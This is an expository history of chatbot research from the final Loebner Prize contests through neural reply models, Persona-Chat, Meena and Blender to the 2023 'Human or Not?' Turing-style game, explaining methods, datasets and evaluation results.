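AISB, a British society for research on artificial intelligence, took over the Loebner Prize in 2014 and held it at Bletchley Park. Loebner died in December 2016. In 2017 AISB replaced live typing, which Christian had exploited, with whole messages. The 2018 contest was the last in which judges compared programs with hidden people.

The organiser, who signed himself Andrew, explained why in *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019), a post on a forum for chatbot developers. He wrote that the prize in its traditional form was "unsustainable". He said that AISB now needed sponsors but could not find them, because Bletchley Park, though historically ideal, was too out of the way for the public. Entrants had also complained about the rules, and he thought that many people were tired of "a recurring meeting of the same few entrants and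 technologies". In the early 1990s, Shieber had predicted this kind of stagnation.

The replies on the forum were friendly but divided. Garner blamed the 20 screening questions and the expert judges for ruining the recent contests. Another developer wanted to drop the hidden humans and ask judges which conversation was the most natural, since no program had lasted more than about five questions without giving itself away. Garner objected that this was true only of recent contests, as his own program had fooled two judges in 1998. A third worried that the prize would become another trade show and asked what would happen to Loebner's gold medal.

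AISB held the new event at Swansea University from 12 to 15 September 2019. According to Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019), the event had 17 chatbots, an art exhibition, workshops for more than 200 schoolchildren and over 300 visitors. Visitors talked to the programs knowing they were programs, and both they and a jury voted for the ones they liked. Mitsuku won the prize for the most humanlike program for the fifth time. With no confederate and no chance of mistaking a program for a person, the event was a popularity poll, and it produced no pass rate to compare with the earlier ones.

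There was no contest in 2020. That November, the BBC's *Robot Bores* described the prize as "now defunct", and in August 2026 AISB's page for the prize (AISB 2019) still had Mitsuku's win in Swansea at the top.

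## Learning to reply from recorded conversations, 2011 to 2019

Steve Worswick was still winning the Loebner Prize with hand-written patterns in 2019, but most academic work on chatbots had turned to other methods by then. According to Csáky's *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models* (2019), neural networks that learn replies from recorded conversations quickly replaced older methods from about 2015. These networks could use a large corpus, so researchers could start to find out which faults more conversation data would fix.

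### The shortage

Serban and colleagues estimated in their survey that neural networks need hundreds of millions or even billions of words. They also explained that the amount varies, because a program needs more examples when people raise more subjects and have more ways of talking about them. They imagined two equally large sets of calls to a bus information line. In one the operator reads from a script, and in the other he improvises and chats. A program would learn the scripted operator's job more easily, though it would sound pedantic and could not make small talk. Open-domain conversation is much more varied than either set of calls.

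The recordings most like casual chat were tiny by this standard. They included phone calls between volunteers on set topics, talk in British hair salons and post offices, and London teenagers' conversations, which other teenagers secretly recorded with a Walkman. All the spontaneous English speech in the survey totals about 32 million words, and nearly a third of that comes from a database for studying how people, mostly children, learn languages.

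In 2017, a team at the University of Edinburgh needed conversations to train a chatbot for a competition. Krause, Damonte and colleagues (2017) report in *Edina* that they went through the corpora in the survey and found the suitable ones too small, too artificial or too hard to obtain. They named the scarcity of "clean, unbiased and comprehensive datasets of open-ended conversation" as one of two main obstacles, along with coverage.

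The internet was full of written conversation, and the survey lists one collection of 1.7 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit. Krause and colleagues wanted clean data, in this case casual talk between two people on a recognisable subject, which was much harder to find.

### Replying as translating

Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, ran the first large experiment with replies learned from the internet. They collected about 1.3 million conversations from Twitter and kept the first two messages of each. They then trained translation software on these pairs, treating the first message as foreign-language text and the reply as its English translation.

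Software of this type learns a table of short phrases that tend to correspond. For a new message *s*, it searches for the reply *r* with the best combined score. The main components are P(r|s) and P(s|r), which measure how well the phrases in the two messages go together, and P(r), which measures whether the reply reads like something people write.

At first the software repeated the user's message, because messages and replies were in the same language and each word's strongest match was itself. When somebody wrote about slowly making a soup that smelled gorgeous, the program's reply ended "and you smell gorgeous!" Ritter and colleagues removed phrase pairs in which one phrase contained the other, and penalised replies that shared many words with the message.

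Matching words in a reply to the words they answered in the message was also hard. In a standard set of French and English sentences, the software confidently matched an average of 14 pairs of words per sentence, but for tweets it matched only 1.7. Ritter and colleagues therefore considered every pair of short phrases and kept the 5 million pairs least likely to be associated by chance. The strongest pairs included "wish me luck" with "good luck" and "how are you" with "i'm good", but also "potter" with "harry".

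They then showed paid raters 200 tweets, each with two possible replies, and asked which was better. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The translation program beat a randomly chosen common reply 88% of the time. It also beat two programs that copied existing replies from the corpus, winning 64.5% of comparisons against one and 59.3% against the other. It beat the reply a real person had written 14.5% of the time.

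That last comparison resembles a three-party test, except that the raters chose the better reply instead of guessing which writer was human. Ritter and colleagues had also discarded human replies that ignored the tweet, which made the remaining ones harder for their program to beat. They thought adding more data was one obvious way to improve the program, since 1.3 million pairs was very little by the standards of translation.

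### One word at a time

*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015), a paper from Google, replaced the table of phrases with a recurrent neural network. The network reads a remark one word at a time and updates a list of numbers that summarises what it has read so far. When the remark ends, the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a word, feeds it back in as input and continues until it picks a marker that ends the reply.

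For a remark *S* and a reply *T* made up of the words t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(T|S) = P(t₁|S) × P(t₂|S, t₁) × … × P(tₙ|S, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose the remark is "How are you?" and the network gives "fine" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "thanks" a probability of 0.4 as the next, and stopping there a probability of 0.5. The reply "fine thanks" then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04. If the person in the corpus answered "fine thanks", training changes the network's settings slightly to increase this probability. Repeating this over millions of examples trains the network to give a high P(T|S) to the replies that people gave.

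Vinyals and Le trained one network on 30 million words and punctuation marks from a company's computer helpdesk, and a larger one on 923 million from film subtitles. They used perplexity to measure how well each network predicted conversations it had not seen. A perplexity of 17 means the network was, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely ones. The subtitle network scored 17, while a model that looked only at the previous four words scored 28. On the helpdesk chats, the smaller network scored 8 and the simpler model 18.

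The subtitle network correctly answered that a cat has a tail and cannot fly, and that Luke Skywalker is a hero, although most of these questions did not appear in its training data. To answer them, Wallace or Worswick would have needed a pattern for each kind of question, or a table of facts about cats. The network also gave wrong answers, such as that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two.

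Vinyals and Le had four people compare their neural network's answers to 200 questions with Cleverbot's. At least three of the four preferred the network's answer on 97 questions, preferred Cleverbot's on 60 and called 20 a tie. No three judges agreed on the other 23. Vinyals and Le described Cleverbot as rule-based, but it reused lines that people had typed to it. Their result therefore agrees with Ritter's finding that newly composed replies beat replies taken from other people's conversations.

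The comparison used standalone questions, so it did not test whether either program could hold a conversation, and Vinyals and Le doubted that theirs could. They admitted to optimising "the wrong objective function", because people talk to exchange information over many turns, while their network learned only to predict the next reply. They also thought the network would find it hard to pass the Turing test because it lacked a coherent personality.

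### What the corpora contained

Researchers chose their corpora largely by what they could get. The table lists the main ones, along with two much smaller sets that researchers paid people to write.

| Corpus | Size | Main defect for learning to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Film subtitles | Over 1 billion words | No record of who is speaking |
| Twitter | 1.3 million conversations in 2011, later over 100 million exchanges | Two or three short messages each, full of slang |
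| Ubuntu help logs | Nearly 1 million dialogues, 100 million words | Technical talk from a crowded chat room |
| Reddit | 1.7 billion comments | Long posts, with any number of people |
| Edina self-dialogues | 24,283 dialogues, 3.7 million words | One person writes both sides |
| Persona-Chat | 10,907 dialogues | Strangers play characters assigned to them |

Film subtitles cover a wide range of subjects, and Serban and colleagues cite studies that found film dialogue quite close to spontaneous speech, but less garbled and repetitive. However, subtitle files don't identify the speaker of each line. Vinyals and Le assumed that every sentence came from a different character than the one before, so whenever a character spoke two sentences in a row, the network learned to answer the first with the second. The lines also refer to things shown on screen, which the network had no access to.

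Twitter users wrote to each other about everyday life, but tweets were limited to 140 characters, so they abbreviated heavily. They also referred to news that their messages did not explain. Some wrote stage directions, such as "\*waves goodbye and leaves\*" instead of "goodbye", and Serban and colleagues found that programs trained on Twitter could be quite good at this play-acting.

The Ubuntu logs come from a chat room where volunteers helped people with the Ubuntu operating system. Everybody typed into the same room, so researchers had to guess which messages belonged together. They often missed one, which left dialogues that even a person would struggle to follow. The logs also contain many rare words, such as the names of commands, and answers that go out of date with each new version of the software.

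None of the four large corpora contained conversations like those in a contest, where a judge types to a stranger for several minutes with no set topic.

### "I don't know"

Networks trained in this way often gave the same few stock answers. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines and asked it what it was doing, what its name was and how old it was. Its top reply to all three was "I don't know". For the question about age, it also ranked "I'm fine" above "Twenty-five". Only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitles contain "I don't know", but that phrase and three other stock lines, such as "Oh my god", made up 32% of the network's replies.

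Suppose, for example, that 100 people are asked what they did on Sunday. Four say "I don't know" and the other 96 each describe something different. "I don't know" is then the most probable reply, at 4%, compared with 1% for each of the others. A program that always gives the most probable reply will say "I don't know" every time, although 96% of the people gave a real answer. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) attributes the fault to this pattern, in which dull replies resemble one another and interesting ones are all different.

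A bigger corpus would not fix this, because the network would estimate the 4% and the 1% more accurately but still rank "I don't know" first. The training method came from translation, where a sentence has only a few good versions, so the most probable one is usually a sensible choice. A remark in conversation has thousands of good replies, and the most probable one is often the least interesting.

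Li and colleagues corrected for this by asking how much more likely a reply becomes because of the remark. They gave each reply the score

log P(T|S) − λ log P(T)

where P(T) is the probability of the reply whatever the remark, and λ is a number that sets the size of the penalty for common replies. With λ at 0, the score is the ordinary one. With λ at 1, it becomes log [P(T|S) ÷ P(T)], which measures only how far the remark has raised the probability of the reply. This quantity is called mutual information, and speech recognition researchers had used it since the 1980s.

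The next table applies the formula to two possible answers to the question about Sunday, using invented probabilities, natural logarithms and a λ of 0.5.

| Reply | Probability after the remark | Probability overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.91 + 2.30 = −1.61 |
| "We drove to the coast" | 0.005 | 0.00001 | −5.30 + 5.76 = 0.46 |

Before the correction, "I don't know" is four times as likely as the trip to the coast. But the question has only doubled the probability of "I don't know", while making the trip 500 times as likely. The corrected score ranks the trip first, as it would for any λ above about 0.2.

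The penalty could also discourage good grammar, because P(T) is high for any fluent sentence as well as for dull ones, and the first version did produce ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues noticed that the errors tended to come late in a sentence, while the first few words largely determined what the rest would be about, so they applied the penalty only to the first words.

They also tried a version that avoids P(T) altogether. By Bayes' theorem, the score can be rewritten, apart from a term that is the same for every reply, as

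(1 − λ) log P(T|S) + λ log P(S|T)

The second part measures how easily one could guess the remark from the reply. "We drove to the coast" narrows down the question a good deal, while "I don't know" hardly narrows it at all. Li and colleagues calculated this by training a second network to predict remarks from replies, then used it to re-rank a long list of candidate replies from the first. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull* (2018), which also considers the training objective a possible cause of dullness, points out that this method needs an extra network and a varied list of candidates. Re-ranking cannot help much if every candidate is dull, and this version did gain less than the other on the subtitles.

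The measured effects were moderate. The first version raised the share of distinct word pairs in the output from 1.4% to 6.6% on subtitles. On Twitter, raters compared the second version's replies with the uncorrected network's for 1,000 messages. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 0.11, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.14. They had told the raters to prefer the more specific reply, so some of this gain comes from the instructions.

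A specific reply can still be poor. When somebody said "I'm losing my grip", the ordinary network replied that it didn't know what they were talking about, and the corrected one replied, "I'm the only one in the world." The corrected network did better when asked how much time it had, replying "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." instead of "I don't know."

Li and colleagues trained the networks in the usual way and used the new score only to choose among replies, partly so that they could adjust λ without retraining. So the network had already learned plenty of interesting replies, but the earlier rule for choosing a reply rarely selected them.

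The rule for choosing words probably isn't the whole explanation. Krause and colleagues had their network pick words at random according to their probabilities, with some preference for the likelier ones, and still found its replies "general and vague". The corpora are probably part of the cause. In a film, the right answer to "What are you doing?" depends on what the character is doing, which the subtitles don't show. Without that information, only a vague reply is safe. Csáky similarly argues that chatbots should receive more information than the words of the conversation, such as the speaker's mood and persona.

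### A lawyer and a doctor

Vinyals and Le asked the subtitle network "What is your job?" and it answered that it was a lawyer, but when they asked "What do you do?" it answered that it was a doctor. Cleverbot, which reused people's lines, contradicted itself in the same way. The network composed its own sentences, but it had learned from the lines of thousands of film characters, and the lines were not labelled by speaker. It worked out the most likely answer to each wording separately, so the two answers described different people.

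The subtitle corpus did not record who was speaking, so a network could not learn from it that a person's answers should agree with one another. More subtitles would not have fixed this, just as more users would not have fixed the problem in Cleverbot.

In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), Zhang, Dinan and colleagues blamed the main faults of chatbots partly on the lack of a good public corpus of small talk, so they paid people to create one, called Persona-Chat. They first asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to invent 1,155 characters and describe each in about five short sentences. One was a vegetarian who likes swimming, whose father used to work for Ford and whose favourite band is Maroon 5.

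Zhang and colleagues then paired up workers at random, gave each a character, and asked them to chat and get to know each other. In an early trial, people talked about themselves too much, so the researchers added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them. They collected 10,907 conversations of about 15 messages each. No message could be longer than 15 words, so the whole corpus has at most 2.4 million words, a tiny fraction of the number in the subtitles.

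A program trained on Persona-Chat receives its character's description along with the conversation. In one test, programs had to pick from a list of 20 replies the one that a person had given. One program was right 31.8% of the time without the description and 50.9% with it. Some of that gain came from word matching, since people tend to reuse the words in their description. Zhang and colleagues had expected this and had other workers rewrite each description, so that "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". With the rewritten descriptions, the same program was right 35.4% of the time.

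Workers then chatted with the programs, without knowing they were programs, and rated each partner from 1 to 5. They also tried to pick which of two descriptions was their partner's, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives averages over 100 conversations for each partner.

| Partner | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency | Description picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.36 | 95% |
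| Persona-Chat program, with description | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 81% |
| Persona-Chat program, no description | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.36 | 59% |
| Program trained on Twitter | 3.21 | 1.75 | 1.95 | 57% |
| Program trained on subtitles | 2.85 | 2.13 | 2.15 | 35% |

The description clearly made the program's character easier to recognise. Its consistency rating rose from 3.36 to 3.44, but this increase is much smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings and may be due to chance. The conversations also seem to have become less engaging, perhaps because the program talked about itself more.

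The corpus made a much bigger difference than the description. Programs trained on a couple of million words of the right sort of conversation got far better ratings for engagingness and consistency than programs trained on huge collections of tweets or subtitles. This is the best evidence from the period that the kind of data mattered more than the amount. The comparison favours Persona-Chat, though, because the raters talked to the programs in the same way the workers had talked to each other when they made the corpus. Zhang and colleagues say that the corpus is especially good for the start of a conversation between strangers. A Turing test is also a conversation between strangers, so this would have helped a contest entrant.

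The two best programs in the table chose their replies from sentences people had written in Persona-Chat, by looking for past conversations similar to the current one. Zhang and colleagues also tested networks that composed replies word by word, and these scored about 3.1 for fluency. Composing replies had worked better than copying them for Ritter and for Vinyals and Le, but they had much larger corpora. With a small corpus, it was safer to reuse whole sentences that a person had written.

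### Losing the thread

Many of these programs also lost track of what the conversation was about, as one would expect from their training. Ritter and colleagues kept only the first two messages of each conversation. Vinyals and Le trained the subtitle network to predict each sentence from the one before it. Li and colleagues included one earlier turn with each Twitter message. Training on two or three messages at a time does not teach a network that a remark from ten messages ago might matter.

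The helpdesk network was trained on better data, chats of about 400 words with marks to show whose turn it was, and it could follow a problem for dozens of messages. In one session, a user who couldn't reach the company network got step-by-step instructions and ended up connected. But it could also lose track of what a user had said. Another user said he was using Linux, but the network soon asked whether he had Windows XP or Windows 7, and he repeated that he was using Linux.

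The amount of data may matter here after all. Serban and colleagues compare this network with more complicated ones trained on the Ubuntu logs, a corpus of similar size and purpose, and find the helpdesk conversations much better. They suggest that the helpdesk staff followed a script and so varied less in what they said, while the Ubuntu volunteers each explained problems in their own way. If so, 30 million words were enough for a scripted conversation, but 100 million were not enough for an unscripted one on a single technical subject, and open-domain conversation would need even more.

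The structure of the networks was another limit. Vinyals and Le's network compressed everything it had read into one fixed-length list of numbers, however long the conversation. They tried adding attention, which lets a network look back at individual words, but it did not significantly improve the subtitle network's predictions. It could hardly have helped much, since that network had only one previous sentence to look back at.

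### Conversations made to order

Krause and colleagues were also paying people to converse, for a chatbot called Edina. At first they paired workers, but waiting for a second person slowed the collection, so they asked one person to write both sides of a conversation, which they called a self-dialogue.

The researchers expected self-dialogues, in which one worker writes both sides of a conversation, to read like lists of questions and answers, but the workers often disagreed with themselves or took different points of view. In one, a worker praises *The Sound of Music* and then replies that they can never get into musicals. The self-dialogues also had fewer misunderstandings than conversations between two people, because both speakers knew the same things about the subject. This made them easier for a chatbot to learn from, but gave it few examples of how people resolve misunderstandings.

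The team collected 24,283 self-dialogues about films, music and sport from 2,717 workers, about 20,000 of them in roughly 20 days, and rejected only 145 dialogues. The total cost was $17,947.54, or roughly half a cent a word. At that price, the billion words that a neural network might need would have cost about $5 million, and collecting them would have required many more topics.

Edina used the self-dialogues mainly as a store of replies. When a user spoke, the program looked for a similar line in the store and gave the reply that followed it. Rare words counted for much more than common ones, so a match on "Bowie" mattered more than a match on "favourite". A word with twice the rarity weight added 64 times as much to the raw score. If the best match was poor, the program tried something else, such as asking a question that would lead the user back to films or music. Hand-written rules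 supplied about 16% of Edina's replies, the store 46%, such questions 17% and a neural network 21%.

Members of the team rated some replies from 1 to 5 without knowing whether they came from the store or from the original worker. The workers' own replies averaged 4.09. Replies from the store averaged 3.08, but 3.60 when the program was most confident of the match, so the match score was some guide to quality. The remarks in this test came from the same self-dialogues, so real users would probably have been harder to answer.

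Edina's weakness was that its parts did not track one another's replies, so it could express inconsistent tastes. In a conversation that the team printed as a success, it tells a user that it is a major David Bowie fan, then names a Britney Spears song as its favourite, and soon afterwards says that it adores Guns N' Roses. The first line came from the store of self-dialogues, which had plenty of material about Bowie, and the other two came from hand-written rules.

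### Ratings from Alexa users

Edina competed in the Alexa Prize, which Amazon started in 2017 for university teams. Gontier, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *The RLLChatbot*, describe how it worked. Anyone with an Amazon Echo, a speaker that answers spoken questions, could ask the Alexa assistant to chat about a subject. Alexa passed them to one of the teams' chatbots without saying which. The aim was to keep up a conversation for 20 minutes. Afterwards the user rated the conversation from 1 to 5, and the team with the highest average won.

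This differed greatly from the Loebner Prize. The questioners were ordinary customers at home who knew they were talking to a machine. They rated how much they enjoyed the conversation, so their ratings cannot be converted into a pass rate. Speech recognition errors also made the task harder than typed conversation.

Through the prize, the teams also got conversations between real users and their own chatbots, which no public corpus offered. The Edina team kept the logs and used them to rewrite and extend its rules, much as Mauldin had done with Julia. Amazon also gave the teams a list of what users said most often across all the chatbots. Krause and colleagues do not report any user ratings or how much the logs improved the program, so it isn't clear how useful this data was to them.

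Gontier and colleagues give a better idea of what ratings could do. They entered a chatbot in ConvAI, a text competition held the same year, in which people discussed a news article with a hidden partner and voted individual messages up or down. The team had no earlier conversations of this kind to train a single network on, so it used several existing programs to suggest replies and another network to choose among them.

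The organisers' first round produced 2,778 conversations, but only 441 involved a chatbot. The team extracted 8,902 messages with votes from the whole set and used them to train the first version of the network that chose replies. They then collected more conversations themselves, with human judgments of the replies, and the network trained on this new data was significantly better at ranking the preferred replies near the top.

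These methods used people's opinions to choose between replies, which takes much less data than learning to write them. Several thousand votes could improve how a system chose replies, but were too few to teach a network English.

Models still had to learn to write from large corpora, and researchers found a way to give those corpora some of Persona-Chat's advantages. *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents* (2018) criticises Persona-Chat as artificial and limited, with little more than 1,000 characters. It instead uses simple rules to build characters from what Reddit users had written about themselves. This produced over 5 million personas and more than 700 million conversations without paying anyone to play a character.

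A network trained first on the Reddit conversations and then on Persona-Chat got the best results yet on Persona-Chat's own tests. Training on Persona-Chat alone had worked better than training on much larger but unsuitable corpora, and adding hundreds of millions of roughly suitable conversations improved the results further. Serban and colleagues had similarly suggested training a program on a large body of general text and then adjusting it with human feedback. After 2019, researchers did this with far larger networks.

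## Models trained on billions of words, 2020 to 2024

In January 2020, a team at Google described Meena, a chatbot trained on 40 billion words of conversation. That was more than 40 times as many as Vinyals and Le's subtitle network had, so Meena was a fair test of whether chatbots sounded wrong because they had too little conversation to learn from.

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained a network on public social media conversations. Replies in these conversations branch like a tree, and the team treated each path down the tree as a separate conversation. The network learned to predict each message from up to seven earlier ones. The team removed messages that contained links, messages repeated more than 100 times, and anything by an author with "bot" in their username, which left 867 million examples.

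Meena has 2.6 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. It is a Transformer, a type of network that can look back at each word of the recent conversation instead of compressing everything into one list of numbers. Training took 30 days on 2,048 processor cores and went through the whole corpus 164 times. Even with this much text, the network began to memorise its examples, so the team had to switch off random parts of it during training. A network of this size could have benefited from more text.

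### Old and new chatbots on one scale

The team wanted a measure that would work for any chatbot, however it produced its replies. They had people chat with each program for 14 to 28 messages, and raters judged whether each of its replies made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it is not specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. A reply about never getting enough of Roger Federer is both sensible and specific.

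The score is the average of the two percentages, which the team called the sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA. If eight of a program's ten replies make sense and five of those are also specific, it scores (80 + 50) ÷ 2 = 65%.

The second question is meant to catch generic replies. To show why it was needed, the team wrote GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of prompts, raters thought 70% of its replies made sense, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural network from Microsoft. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its overall score was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

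The next table gives the scores from free conversation.

| Partner | Source of replies | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 86% |
| Meena, final version | Network, with extra rules for choosing replies | 79% |
| Meena, as trained | Network | 72% |
| Mitsuku | Hand-written patterns | 56% |
| Cleverbot | Lines typed by earlier users | 56% |
| DialoGPT | Smaller network | 48% |

Mitsuku and Cleverbot's author had both won the Loebner Prize, but its changing rules made results hard to compare. Here the best hand-written program and a large trained network were judged on the same two questions, whether a reply made sense and whether it was specific. Averaged over the two, Mitsuku scored 30 points below people and Meena 7 points below. Mitsuku made sense more often than Cleverbot (72% of replies against 68%), while Cleverbot was more often specific (45% against 40%). One would expect this difference,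 since one careful author wrote Mitsuku's replies and Cleverbot's came from many strangers.

The comparison between Meena and other chatbots is rough. Mitsuku's hosts told the Google team that the version on the web was not the one that had competed for the Loebner Prize. Google volunteers chatted with Mitsuku, while paid workers chatted with Cleverbot and DialoGPT. Greetings and goodbyes, which Mitsuku and Cleverbot handled well, may have made up a good part of these short conversations. People also knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so Meena's 79% score can't be compared with a Turing test pass rate.

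### Predicting text and making sense

The team also trained many versions of Meena and measured the perplexity of each on conversations it had not seen. Versions with lower perplexity, meaning they predicted replies better, had higher SSA scores, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in those scores. Vinyals and Le had worried that predicting the next reply was the wrong objective for a chatbot, but Meena was trained with no other objective.

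This only partly supports the scarce-data diagnosis. The versions differed in size, design and training time, but all learned from the same 40 billion words. The experiment therefore shows that networks that learned more from a given text conversed better. It did not test the effect of training on more or less text. The team thought a lower perplexity might bring Meena up to the human score, but said they did not know whether the trend would continue.

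The way Meena chose its replies also made a large difference. When it was asked "Why do you like the ocean?", its ten most probable replies were all versions of "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean, I love it." Li and colleagues had found the same problem in smaller networks, and training on 40 billion words had not removed it. The Google team's solution was simpler than theirs. The program generated 20 replies, picking words at random according to their probabilities, and used the most probable one. For the ocean question, this produced a reply about snorkelling, moving to Hawaii and studying marine biology. Generating 20 replies instead of one raised the score by about 10 points, but generating 400 made the replies less sensible.

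The final seven points, from 72% to 79%, also came from changes made after training. Limiting the random choice to the 40 most likely words at each step added two points. A rule against repetition added the other five. Before that rule, Meena had repeated itself in about a third of its conversations. In one, a user asked for a lame joke, and Meena eventually told the one about the scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. It then said that a chicken had crossed the road because he was outstanding in his field, and that a mouse was trapped in a bag for the same reason. When the user said "i think i broke you", Meena replied that this was because the user was outstanding in their field.

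### Fine-tuning and longer replies

Three months later, a team at Facebook published a chatbot called Blender and tested more directly what mattered besides scale. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) first trained networks on 1.5 billion Reddit comments. They then fine-tuned the networks, which means they continued the training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. These came from four collections of conversations between paid workers. The first was based on Persona-Chat. In the second, a listener responded to somebody's emotional situation, and in the third, a speaker discussed a subject with the help of Wikipedia. The fourth mixed all three skills. Together the collections held about 460,000 messages, or one for every 3,300 Reddit comments.

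The second change was a minimum reply length of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "I don't know" is much shorter than that, so the program had to say more.

Paid readers compared two chatbots by looking at a conversation with each, side by side. They chose which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time and which sounded more human. The table shows how often readers preferred each version of Blender to Meena, based on the conversations Google had published.

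| Parameters | Fine-tuned | Minimum length | Preferred for a long talk | Sounded more human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | No | Yes | 53% | 56% |
| 2.7 billion | Yes | No | 50% | 46% |
| 2.7 billion | Yes | Yes | 75% | 65% |
| 9.4 billion | Yes | Yes | 67% | 66% |
| 90 million | Yes | Yes | 61% | 59% |

With neither the fine-tuning nor the length rule, the 2.7-billion-parameter network was about level with Meena, and with both it won easily. The smallest network, with a thirtieth as many parameters, did at least as well with both as the 2.7-billion-parameter network did without fine-tuning. Training on a small amount of suitable conversation thus helped about as much as making the network much larger, as Zhang and colleagues' results with Persona-Chat had suggested.

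The largest network's results complicate Google's finding about perplexity. It predicted text only slightly better than the middle one (perplexities of 12.2 and 13.3 on Reddit), and readers who compared the two directly preferred the middle one 56% of the time. That preference could be due to chance, but the comparison gives no evidence that slightly better prediction makes a network a better conversation partner.

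Some of the gain from longer replies may reflect readers' preference for length rather than a better chatbot. Blender's replies averaged 9.5 tokens without the minimum-length rule and 21.3 with it, while people chatting with each other averaged 18. Meena averaged 10.4, so it may have lost partly because its replies were short.

When readers compared Blender's conversations with conversations between two people, they preferred Blender 49% of the time. Roller and colleagues warned against taking this as near-human performance, because their test could not detect Blender's main faults. For example, in 100 conversations Blender used "do you have" 110 times, while people used it six times in the same number of messages. Each reader saw only one or two conversations, so the repetition went unnoticed, as Eugene Goostman's had. When the team trained a version to avoid the phrases Blender overused,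 readers liked it no better.

Blender also tended to claim the same pets and tastes as its partner. Its memory went back only 128 tokens, and it could forget that a user had a dog and ask what pets they had. The team tested it on a pun that Meena had made, that horses go to "Hayvard". Blender could say where Harvard is and what horses are, and it once claimed to get the joke, but its other answers showed that it didn't.

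### "Just chat about anything"

Blender and Meena both did well at conversations between strangers that began with "Hi!" and had no set topic. Two linguistics and speech researchers argued that such conversations are strange, and that they make poor training data and a poor test.

Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, used a list of 39 kinds of conversation that earlier researchers had drawn up from the diaries of 48 university students. It includes gossip, making plans, breaking bad news, complaining and asking someone out. Two people sorted 50 of Meena's published conversations into these kinds, and both labelled 44 of them small talk. They also sorted 50 of the conversations between people that Google had collected for comparison, and 49 were small talk. People therefore kept to small talk because nobody had given them anything else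 to do, not because their partner was a machine.

In a small pilot, a tester then tried 16 of the 39 kinds of conversation, such as deciding together how to spend $1,000, with both Blender and a person. Five readers compared each pair of conversations on a scale from −3 (definitely Blender) to 3 (definitely the human). When they were asked which sounded more human, the median was 3 for 11 of the 16 kinds, and only persuasion was close. Even in small talk, where Facebook's readers had seen almost no difference, the person clearly sounded more human. The pilot had only one tester, one human partner and one conversation of each kind. The tester also kept pressing the point when Blender's answers stopped making sense, though a program that could converse about anything should be able to cope with that.

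Skantze and Doğruöz (2023), in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, explain the result through common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that two speakers know they share, including the reason for their conversation. Two people who talk about Paris may be recalling a holiday, asking for advice or planning a trip together, and each purpose calls for different remarks. Human conversation varies because these situations vary. The paradox is that when researchers remove the situation to make a conversation as open as possible, they get only one narrow kind of talk.

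If this is right, suitable conversation was still scarce in 2020. Social media had plenty of text, but paid workers told to get to know a stranger were producing more and more of the same kind of conversation. The argument is less damaging to the Turing test itself, although Skantze and Doğruöz suggest that Turing's game may have inspired the habit of testing chatbots without any context. Turing's judge and witnesses have a shared purpose, since they all know the judge is trying to catch a machine, and interrogation is one of the 39 kinds of conversation on the list.

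### Two-minute chats with 1.5 million players

By 2023, the most capable models had learned from general text, only part of which was conversation. Companies had then trained them further on people's ratings of their answers, which made them useful assistants but poor contestants in Turing tests. When Skantze and Doğruöz asked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, for its favourite sport, it replied that a language model cannot have one. To pass for human, such a model needed a prompt, meaning written instructions given before the conversation.

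*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game built at AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. Players chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a program, then guessed which it was. Messages could have at most 100 characters, and players had 20 seconds to write each one, so most chats had four or five messages from each side. In the first month, over 1.5 million people played and made more than 10 million guesses.

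The programs ran on several models, including GPT-4 and AI21's Jurassic-2. Each prompt described a character. Maria, for instance, was a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who was witty, made spelling mistakes, refused to answer factual questions and was bad at maths. Some prompts included local weather and news, so that a question about the day's events would not expose the program. The programs also waited before replying, to imitate typing, and some left the chat as if offended.

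Players guessed correctly in 68% of chats overall, with 60% correct in chats with programs and 73% in chats with people. They took programs for human in 40% of chats, compared with 73% for real people, so even in two minutes they could distinguish the two to a considerable extent. Comparing these pass rates is more useful than the comparisons made by Jannai and colleagues, who noted that 60% is not much better than chance and that 68% is close to Turing's forecast of 70%. Turing's forecast was for a judge choosing between two players after five minutes, and the 68% includes chats with no program in them.

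The large number of chats also made it possible to see what misled players. Players who commented on spelling identified the program only 54.7% of the time, probably because many took a mistake as a sign of a person. Players failed to recognise vulgar programs nearly half the time, and they recognised rude people as human in 86.7% of chats. Requests that an AI would normally refuse were a better test, exposing programs 64.9% of the time. Some players pretended to be programs for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases people typed. Three quarters of their partners still recognised them as human.

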